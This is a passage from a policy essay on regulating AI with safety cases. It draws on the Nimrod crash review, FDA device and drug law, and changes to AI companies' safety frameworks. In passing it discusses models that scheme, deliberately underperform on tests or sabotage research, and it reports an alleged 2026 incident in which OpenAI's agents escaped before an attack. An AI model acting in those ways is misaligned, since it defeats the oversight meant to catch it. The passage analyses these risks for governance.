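The ministry's incentives were also poor. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that airworthiness had come first in the late 1990s, but that by 2004 an officer's career depended on controlling costs. The two men in charge of the Nimrod team were preoccupied with savings and reorganisation and gave the safety case less attention than it needed.

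The ministry also lost some of its expertise through the cuts. It abolished the post of chief engineer of the air force, stopped full airworthiness audits and lost its flight safety inspectorate. An internal review had warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience, but officials dismissed the concerns as "crew-room level" comment. Practice is of limited use to an organisation that is losing its experienced staff.

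However, the ministry dropped these checks to save money, not because the Nimrod had a safety case. So the Nimrod story is good evidence that authors can be one-sided and that people approve documents they have not read, but it provides little evidence about whether a safety case leads people to relax other safeguards.

The assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway is the most worrying failure for AI, because it came from experience. Someone who has reviewed 20 safety cases for models that never caused a visible disaster may read the next one less carefully.

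### Leveson's case against the method

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, goes much further than Haddon-Cave and opposes introducing the safety case system in the United States. She argued against it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), written after she advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

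Leveson argues that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors, so asking them to judge each argument on its merits does not solve the problem. A regulator also cannot be an expert in every kind of argument a company might choose. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand in detail, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how officials could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

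Reviewing safety cases also takes many people. Norway had about 100 highly qualified staff overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson expected an American safety case system to deteriorate until it provided no adequate oversight.

She also provides some evidence that safety cases can weaken other safeguards, though it is only her impression from conversations with people in government and industry who contacted her about her paper. She came to believe that some American companies wanted safety cases to escape strict procedural standards. A government could guard against this by adding safety cases to its existing rules instead of replacing those rules. Tracy White, another member of the list, replied that a good safety case would include the usual standards and explain why following them is enough, an explanation that fixed rules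 do not require.

Leveson's argument from accident records is weaker. She claimed in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Britain introduced offshore safety cases because of a disaster, so a bad record may be the reason for the system rather than its result. Leveson also cites civil aviation, which has an excellent record without safety cases but differs from oil drilling in many other ways. She herself warned the mailing list that linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation is "dicey at best".

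Her points about bias and expertise apply at least as strongly to AI. But she prefers fixed rules based on historical precedent, and AI has little precedent to base them on.

### How little anyone knows about whether safety cases work

Some of the method's own developers share Leveson's complaint about evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where researchers helped to develop the modern method. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), they warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They reject the criticism that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

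The main study they found on effectiveness relied entirely on published literature and interviews, and little of that literature was systematic. They describe reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. They found little serious research into whether spending money on a safety case improves safety more than spending it on something else, such as following detailed technical standards.

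Practitioners' good opinion of safety cases does not prove that safety cases improve safety. Habli and colleagues point out that producing them could give engineers the impression that they are valuable even if they did nothing for safety. People could then have false assurance about the whole method as well as about a particular system.

Safety cases, like most other safety work, lack good evidence that they are effective, because companies rarely share their documents and no manager wants to pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues do not conclude that safety cases fail. They recommend watching how engineers work and comparing rival explanations of what safety cases do, including pessimistic ones. The evidence is too limited to show whether safety cases prevent accidents, so a government that requires them early for AI should not count on them for protection. The argument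 for requiring them early has to rest on what regulators and developers learn.

### Greenblatt's doubt that good ones will arrive in time

Weak safety cases would be easier to tolerate if strong ones were likely to replace them before AI became much more dangerous. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this will happen if progress is fast. He considers AI that outperforms the best human experts and could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A high-assurance safety case would have to show that either outcome is very unlikely, perhaps with a total risk below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime. If companies built such AI within four years, he gave them less than a 20 per cent chance of making a safety case that strong.

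One obstacle is that a company would have to protect its models from theft by even the most capable states, which he thinks no company is likely to achieve in that time.

The other is scheming. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance that the evidence will look favourable enough for him to lower his probability of scheming to around 3 per cent. Reducing the risk further, to 0.25 per cent, would take another argument that cuts it more than tenfold, such as showing that safeguards would stop a scheming model. He thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold cut is infeasible at an acceptable cost.

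Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, AI would add the equivalent of six years of work to the research. But five of those years would come from AI systems that make research ten times faster, and the company would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

He also expects companies to carry on without a high-assurance safety case. Pausing until they had one could take many years and would ruin a company that paused alone. He thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause anyway, because it could use its models to reduce the risks that others create. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will make the much smaller sacrifice of stopping for a few weeks.

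Greenblatt would therefore rather have researchers analyse how large the risk is and look for evidence of danger that outsiders can understand and act on. He wants more work on safety techniques that would help even a developer in a hurry. He also suggests that people who disagree with him write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. For company transparency he favours risk reports, as does Joshua Clymer, according to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a collection of expert views. Clymer says safety cases take more work than risk reports and set stricter conditions for AI development to go ahead.

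These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and they concern the hardest kind of safety case. Clymer thinks companies could already give high assurance against some kinds of misuse. Greenblatt's argument about pauses depends heavily on the assumption that companies act alone. A law that bound every serious competitor would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of waiting. Greenblatt accepts that someone much more optimistic about regulation could reach a different conclusion.

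If he is right about the companies, though, calling the document a safety case can falsely reassure people, since the developer will go ahead whether or not the argument succeeds. A developer can publish a risk report without claiming that the model is safe enough. Officials could learn to check evidence and find omissions by reading risk reports, but they would get less practice at deciding how much evidence is enough.

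### Testing four remedies

A government that still wants early safety cases could try to limit the damage with four rules, though none of them deals with every source of false assurance.

| Remedy | One-sided authors | Length taken for rigour | Approval without reading | Relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory status | No effect | No effect | Helps a little | Helps a little |
| Mandatory list of known gaps | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps if it comes first | Helps a little |
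| Independent counter-case | Helps a lot | Helps a little | No effect | Helps a little |
| Ban on citing it in marketing | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps with customers |

If a safety case is only advisory, no permission depends on it. A reviewer then has less reason to approve it before a deadline without checking it carefully, and the company can't claim official approval. But its writers can be just as one-sided and its readers just as hurried. The Nimrods had flown for decades without a safety case, so even an advisory one would probably have reassured the ministry.

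A list of known gaps might have helped the Nimrod crew more. BAE Systems had recorded H73 as open, so an honest list on the first page would have included the fatal hazard. The authors would have had to rank the gaps, however, because a serious one is easy to miss when 40 per cent of the hazards are open. Someone independent would also have had to approve each removal, or the ministry's team could have taken H73 off the list by calling it tolerable. The list would still have left out any gaps the authors hadn't noticed.

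The best remedy for a one-sided safety case is an independent counter-case, written by someone whose job is to find flaws. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method in which the people writing the safety case also look for ways the system may not be safe. This is worth doing, but they still have a reason to overlook flaws because they want to finish the project.

The independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case only had to sign it. An adviser who had to write a counter-case, or a dissent report like those OpenAI wants for its training runs, would find it harder to avoid reading the safety case. But the adviser could now have an AI model write the response, so the reviewer should question the adviser in person. A counter-case also adds to what officials have to read, and a busy official may not read it.

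Banning companies from using safety cases in marketing would protect customers who might otherwise drop their own precautions. It would not have helped with the Nimrod, because the people who needed better information were inside the project. It also would not stop a minister or a journalist from mentioning that a company had filed a safety case, and it could keep customers from hearing about gaps in the safety case. A better rule might let companies mention a safety case only alongside a list of its gaps.

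The government would need further rules to cover what these four do not. It could require the official who approves a safety case to explain the worst remaining hazards in their own words, without help from the people who wrote it. The law could state that having a safety case does not end any existing test or inspection requirement. It could also punish companies for concealing known gaps, since practice with safety cases does not reduce the incentive to conceal them.

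Safety cases can also weaken other safeguards because, as Habli and colleagues note, the money for them is likely to come out of other safety work. A second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultants' fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A regulator could watch for cuts to other safety work by asking AI developers what they spend on testing, security and monitoring before the requirement begins and each year afterwards.

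## Whether weak first requirements get stricter or become permanent

The argument for requiring weak safety cases early assumes that governments will later demand better ones. The weak first standard could instead become entrenched. A rule's wording is only a rough guide to which is happening, because reviewers can start asking for more or less without a change in the text.

### How a weak standard becomes hard to change

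A weak requirement can start to become permanent when a regulator accepts the first safety case. Suppose that case offers little evidence against deliberate underperformance by the model. The next developer can reasonably ask why it has to provide more. Consultants sell templates based on the accepted cases. After reading 20 cases built on one template, reviewers come to regard that amount of evidence as normal.

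Changing a standard also becomes more expensive once developers have invested in meeting it. A developer that has designed its tests, hired its staff and planned its launches around one standard would have to redo much of that work under another. This gives it a reason to lobby against the change, and consultants have one too. A stricter standard would benefit people who would otherwise be harmed in future accidents, but they don't yet know who they are.

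The problem is worse when reviewers compare each new product with an older one. Suppose a regulator clears any product that is at most 2 per cent more likely to fail than its predecessor, a difference too small for most tests to detect. After 20 generations, failures could be 49 per cent more common even though every decision followed the rule.

### Medical devices that resemble older ones

American medical device law has relied on this kind of comparison since 1976, when Congress gave the FDA broad powers to review devices before sale. Congress sorted devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, would have to show that their devices were safe and effective. But many types of device were already on the market, and Congress let them stay. It also let companies sell a new device if they notified the FDA and showed that it was "substantially equivalent" to an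 older one. This route is known as 510(k), after a section of the law.

Congress meant the 510(k) route to be temporary for Class III device types already on sale in 1976. The FDA was supposed to review each type and either require full approval or move it to a lower class. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to finish this review. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies could still use 510(k) for about 20 Class III types, including some artificial hips and automated defibrillators.

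These types stayed on the route so long mainly because it remained open until the FDA acted. The agency had to write a regulation for each type while its staff also handled thousands of new notifications a year. Full reviews also took far more work than 510(k) notifications, 1,200 hours compared with 20 according to figures the Supreme Court cited in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Manufacturers had little reason to press the FDA to act, since it might then ask them for clinical trials.

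The delay mattered for metal-on-metal hips. The FDA cleared one, DePuy's ASR XL, through 510(k) in 2005. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predecessors through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip and a related model in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two models worldwide. The FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hips in 2016, 40 years after the original law.

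The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reviewed the whole system at the FDA's request in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Its committee concluded that 510(k) generally does not assess whether a device is safe and effective, because it compares the device with an older one, and nobody had systematically assessed the 1976 devices at the start of the chain. The committee thought the FDA could not fix this while equivalence remained the test. It advised the agency to stop trying to improve 510(k) and to gather the information needed to design a replacement for medium-risk devices. It did not conclude that the devices on sale were unsafe, because it lacked the data to tell. The FDA said it did not want to abolish 510(k), the industry's main trade association rejected the report, and 510(k) stayed in place.

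The route is sensible for the small changes companies often make to devices, because a new clinical trial for each change would be wasteful. It went wrong when companies used it for high-risk devices even though no one had checked the original devices.

AI companies already justify some safety decisions by a model's similarity to an earlier one. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to considering every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models. Following the EU's code of practice, it can skip an update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". That use is narrow, but Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google applied similar reasoning to a large change in February 2026. An updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for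 Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had also run more. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had asked Google about the release.

### What pushes standards up

Accidents are the most familiar reason weak requirements get stricter, because they make the old rule embarrassing to defend, at least for a few months. Scheduled revisions can have the same effect without a disaster, since they require someone to reconsider the rule. Regulators can also act on ordinary experience, as Britain did when it revised its offshore rules in 2005. Published comparisons can add pressure by showing customers and legislators which company lacks a protection that its rivals have.

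Leading companies may also want rivals held to their own level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, the company he runs, pursues this without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also wants legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. A rule that leading companies ask for may mainly hurt smaller competitors, so the request alone doesn't show that the rule is good.

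### From safe drugs to effective ones

American drug law got stricter twice in 25 years, each time after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend, the company could start selling the drug.

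This was a weak standard by later measures, since it did not formally require a drug to work. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, at first mainly about prices. By the summer of 1962, other senators had removed much of his reform bill. In July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In October Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

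Thalidomide was a safety scandal, but the law that followed is best known for requiring proof that drugs work. Senator Kefauver had already brought that reform before Congress, and the scandal won it enough votes to pass.

Congress also applied the new standard to drugs that had entered the market since 1938. Panels from the National Academy of Sciences began reviewing them in 1966. The reviewers rejected Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, and its maker, Upjohn, went to court to keep selling it but lost in 1970. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. But many drugs from before 1938 escaped the review, and the FDA was still dealing with unapproved old drugs in the 2000s.

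### Why drugs and devices diverged

The FDA oversaw both systems, so a difference between agencies can't explain the outcomes. The question reviewers had to answer probably mattered more. Under the 1938 law, they asked whether a drug was safe, and they could ask for better evidence as they learned what could go wrong. Under 510(k), they mostly asked whether a device was like an earlier device, so the oldest products kept setting the standard.

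The power to refuse drugs also gave reviewers leverage. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's ability to write new rules about testing depends heavily on its ability to keep products off the market. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so they need the regulator's goodwill for future applications as well as the current one. Kelsey used the power to refuse before Congress strengthened it.

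Drug reviewers could also ask for better tests over time. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and experimental methods. The modern randomised trial became prominent only in the late 1940s, so Congress could not usefully have demanded it in 1938. Stricter standards for AI safety cases similarly depend on evaluation science, the research on how to measure what models can do and how far to trust the results. If nobody can test whether a model is deliberately underperforming, a stricter law will mostly make safety cases longer rather than more reliable.

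The contrast between drug and device regulation is only partial. Devices vary more than drugs and change more often, and device rules did get somewhat stricter. The drug law took 24 years to require proof that drugs work, and that change needed a disaster abroad, a stubborn reviewer and a senator sponsoring a bill.

### How three AI companies changed their promises

AI has no equivalent of the 1938 law, and the closest thing to a first standard is the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, so these standards can also get looser.

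| Date | Company | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaces fixed tests with a written argument that a model is far enough below each danger threshold | Unclear |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommends a security level for each threshold and adds an approach to deceptive models | Stricter |
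| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Says that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows release of models rated "High" if safeguards are good enough | Unclear |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds reports on safeguards | Stricter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows weaker safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | Looser |
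| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring one level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds harmful manipulation, and safety case reviews for some internal use | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause if it can't meet its own safety requirements | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Adds public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Stricter |
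| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a separate framework for legal purposes, which adds loss of control | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Redefines its threshold for automated AI research | Unclear |

Roughly, the companies have mostly made their rules for what they examine and report stricter, but loosened their rules for when they have to stop. Counting the rows would be misleading, because dropping a promise to pause matters more than changing a reporting interval.

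OpenAI's change to its release limit is hard to classify as stricter or looser. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the old release scale rated risk after safeguards, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates what a model can do before them. A dangerous model with strong safeguards might pass both, so the effect of the change depends on how strong the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praises the new version's clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but criticises it for leaving out how confident the company must be in its safeguards.

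Anthropic relaxed its security standard in 2025, eight days before first applying it to a model, Claude Opus 4. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the biological and chemical dangers behind the standard involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft of the model. The reasoning is plausible, but a company that relaxes a requirement just before it applies will find it hard to show that convenience played no part.

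### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company dropped the promise because it believed that falling behind less careful rivals could itself be bad for safety. GovAI also notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nonetheless thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

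Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. The old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if crossing a threshold means stopping work worth billions of dollars, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to say it has not. A strict rule can therefore make the evidence used to apply it less reliable.

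The threshold for automated research shows how much room such judgements leave. Anthropic counts it as crossed if, for example, AI's contribution to research plausibly helps double the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means achieving two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a measure of progress by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a constant or slowing overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

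METR, the outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

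Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as recording and analysing all critical AI development work, but does not automatically require a pause. The company also sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside bug hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can push a company to do more, but Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments".

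### Promises that depend on rivals

All three companies have linked some of their safeguards to what competitors do, in different ways. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to reduce safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the other developer.

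Anthropic's clauses mostly add obligations. If Anthropic has a clear lead and is about to develop a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that capability level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to delay until its protections are at least as strong as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

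Suppose two companies are careful and a third, about equally advanced, is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because it would have no clear lead and not all its rivals would be safe. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to somewhat above the careless company's level. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on what others do, so it could also do less. The least careful company could weaken the standard for everyone, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

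These clauses are reasonable, because one company's restraint does little if another releases the same capability without safeguards. But they also make voluntary frameworks weakest when competition is most intense. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

### The complaint about missing risk assessments

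California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, tries to give companies' own promises legal force by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking this law at least three times that year.

The complaint concerns the framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. The framework has three risk tiers and covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control.

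OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The framework's wording gives each side some support. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. But it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and sets out none for manipulation. It would be easier to argue that OpenAI had to assess loss of control than that it had to publish a tier for every category.

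A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated as a high cyber risk. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability.

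The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that Gallagher says is valued at $730 billion. Gallagher also says that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with it. This framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic's more detailed policy remained voluntary. Gallagher's organisation campaigns on the issue, but a company that chooses which of its promises become law does have a reason to promise less.

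### Tightening after the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 put pressure on OpenAI to tighten its rules. In August the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, and would apply stronger safeguards when it scaled up the later stages of training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason, since its models were also reaching the framework's highest thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated a model "Critical" for the first time, which required stronger safeguards. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs.

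OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It argues more generally that governments should agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities evolve. That is close to the argument for early safety cases, which OpenAI itself would have to write.

California has also turned to older laws. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. A court ruling could make companies more careful even if no legislature acts.

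On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause. A company can evidently be stricter than its written policy requires, but it can also resume releases whenever its leaders choose.

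### When a weak start tended to improve

Two American histories and about three years of company documents are a small basis for general rules. Still, they suggest conditions that make improvement more likely:

- **Reviewers judge the product itself.** A developer may reuse evidence from an earlier model, but has to show that it still applies. Resemblance to a model that passed isn't enough.
- **The regulator can refuse.** Kelsey could insist on better evidence because the 1938 law let the FDA block a new drug if the company had not shown that it was safe.
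- **Better tests exist.** Drug law could demand proof of effect partly because researchers had learned how to run controlled trials.
- **Someone has drafted the stricter rule before an accident.** Public attention may last only a few months, which is too short to design a new system.
- **The stricter rule reaches products already in use.** Otherwise companies have a reason to get products onto the market before it arrives, and old products remain as precedents.
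- **Competitors face the same rule.** Anthropic's experience suggests that a costly promise is hard to keep when rivals have not made it.

SB 53 partly meets the last condition, because it applies to all large developers in its scope, but each one writes its own standard. It does not require a regulator to approve a model before release. If developers had to submit safety cases only for information, officials who found a weak argument would also have no power to withhold approval the way Kelsey did. A legislature that starts this way could write the stricter version into the original law, with a date or trigger for it to take effect, so that the weak version doesn't stay in force merely because nobody acts.

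## Provisional rules that are designed to be revised

Writing a stricter version into the original law works only if the legislature already knows what that version should require. For AI safety cases, much of that knowledge will come from reviewing them. A government can instead adopt a provisional rule, which has a built-in date or trigger for revision. The government must decide in advance who will revise the rule, what evidence they will use, and what happens if they can't agree.

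### Experimentalist governance

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin have developed a theory of such rules, which they call experimentalist governance. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it by four elements:

- A central body, the organisations it oversees and interested outsiders provisionally agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress.
- Each organisation is free to pursue the goals in its own way.
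- In return, it reports regularly and takes part in a peer review, which compares its results with those of organisations that tried other methods.
- The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures in response to what the reviews find.

They think this suits situations where nobody knows the solution in advance and no single party can impose one. AI safety fits the first condition well but the second less well, at least within one country, where a legislature can impose a rule on every developer.

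*Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007) uses European water law as one example. A directive from 2000 replaced seven detailed ones and required governments to achieve "good" water status by 2015, but left open how to measure it. National officials then created a forum that the directive had not mentioned. The forum wrote guidance on measuring water quality, which its participants treated as open to revision. The European Commission could make this guidance binding. The participants also reviewed how the forum worked every two years.

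Sabel and Zeitlin would hold an organisation accountable by making it explain its choices to people who know enough to judge them, instead of checking its conduct against a fixed rule. A safety case already does much of this. Experimentalist governance would add a comparison between companies and a commitment to change the requirements when the comparison shows they were poor.

### Penalty defaults

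Companies have little reason to report their failures or accept tougher goals if nothing happens when they refuse. One solution is a penalty default, a harsh fallback rule that takes effect unless the parties cooperate. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in 1989 to explain contract law. When a contract has a gap, courts usually fill it with the term most parties would have chosen. Ayres and Gertner argued that a less popular term can work better if it makes someone reveal information. For example, if sellers are liable only for losses they could have foreseen, a buyer who would suffer an unusually large loss has a reason to warn the seller in advance.

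Sabel and Zeitlin apply this to regulation. At the Florence Electricity Forum, which worked out rules for Europe's electricity market, the Commission periodically threatened to use its powers under competition law. Competition law deals with individual cases after the event, so it could not have produced the detailed rules the forum wrote. But the participants feared its unpredictable results enough to compromise.

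For AI, the fallback could be to require a full and correct safety case. That would amount to a moratorium today, so developers would have a strong reason to agree on workable rules.

The threat has to be believable, though. Suppose sharing its failures would cost a developer $20 million in lost advantage, and a moratorium would cost it $1 billion. It will share them only if it thinks that refusing raises the chance of a moratorium by more than 2 percentage points. With ten developers in the talks, each might decide that its silence would raise the chance by less than that. Part of the penalty should therefore fall on any company that withholds information. The fallback also fails if one of the parties wants it. For example, a developer that has fallen behind might want a moratorium that stopped its rivals' next models.

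### What happens if nobody acts

Provisional rules of this kind are easy to confuse with three other arrangements. Under self-regulation, companies write and revise their own standards, as AI developers do with their safety frameworks. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies test a product under supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed.

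| Arrangement | Who has to report | If nobody acts by the review date |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Nobody | The company's own standard continues |
| Sunset clause | Whoever the law covers | The rule disappears |
| Regulatory sandbox | The selected companies | The trial ends and the ordinary rules apply again |
| Provisional rule with a penalty default | Every company the rule covers | A harsher rule takes effect |

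A company that dislikes a rule can benefit from delay under a sunset clause, but delay hurts it under a penalty default. A sandbox could be a good way to try out a safety case format, but the developers who volunteer might be more careful than others.

### Shared failures in Norwegian offshore oil

*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) studies how Norway regulates offshore oil and gas. The Petroleum Safety Authority issues an "acknowledgement of compliance" instead of an operating permit. The term stresses that permission is provisional and that the agency has not endorsed the company's methods. Even a company that follows the official guidelines has to keep looking for better ones.

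Since 2001 the PSA has published a yearly report on risk across the industry. In 2006 it surveyed wells run by seven operators and found that 18 per cent of the double barriers around them were impaired. It then added a colour-coded rating of wells to the yearly report, and the industry set up a forum on the problem.

The record on gas leaks is more mixed. Leaks peaked in 2000, fell while the PSA and the industry association ran two projects on their causes between 2003 and 2008, and then rose again. A later study of 33 leaks attributed about 60 per cent to manual work and only 20 per cent to equipment failure. Most mistakes in manual work happened during preparation, for example when someone used an out-of-date drawing. The industry wrote a common guideline based on these findings. A single operator would probably have had too few leaks to see the pattern.

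Norway also had two near misses with very similar causes, on the Snorre A platform in 2004 and in the Gullfaks field in 2010. At Gullfaks, gas rose from the reservoir and a favourable wind happened to disperse it. The PSA had demanded improvements after Snorre A, but Sabel and colleagues think its demands contributed to a series of flawed reforms that created new risks. Sharing information about incidents also remained voluntary. Some companies kept their managers out of the industry's forums to protect their reputation or trade secrets, and companies that took part did not have to act on what they learned.

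This study covers one country and has no comparison group, and Sabel helped devise the theory it supports. The study is better evidence that pooled reports reveal the causes of accidents than that they prevent disasters.

Sabel and colleagues also cite research by Lori Bennear on laws in Massachusetts and 13 other states that made companies write plans for reducing toxic chemicals. The planning cut toxic releases by 30 per cent, but only for the first six years. Sabel and colleagues say the reductions did not continue because companies had no duty to carry out the plans and report the results. A law that only required developers to file safety cases might also lose its effect once they had made the easy improvements.

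### How rarely American regulators planned to learn

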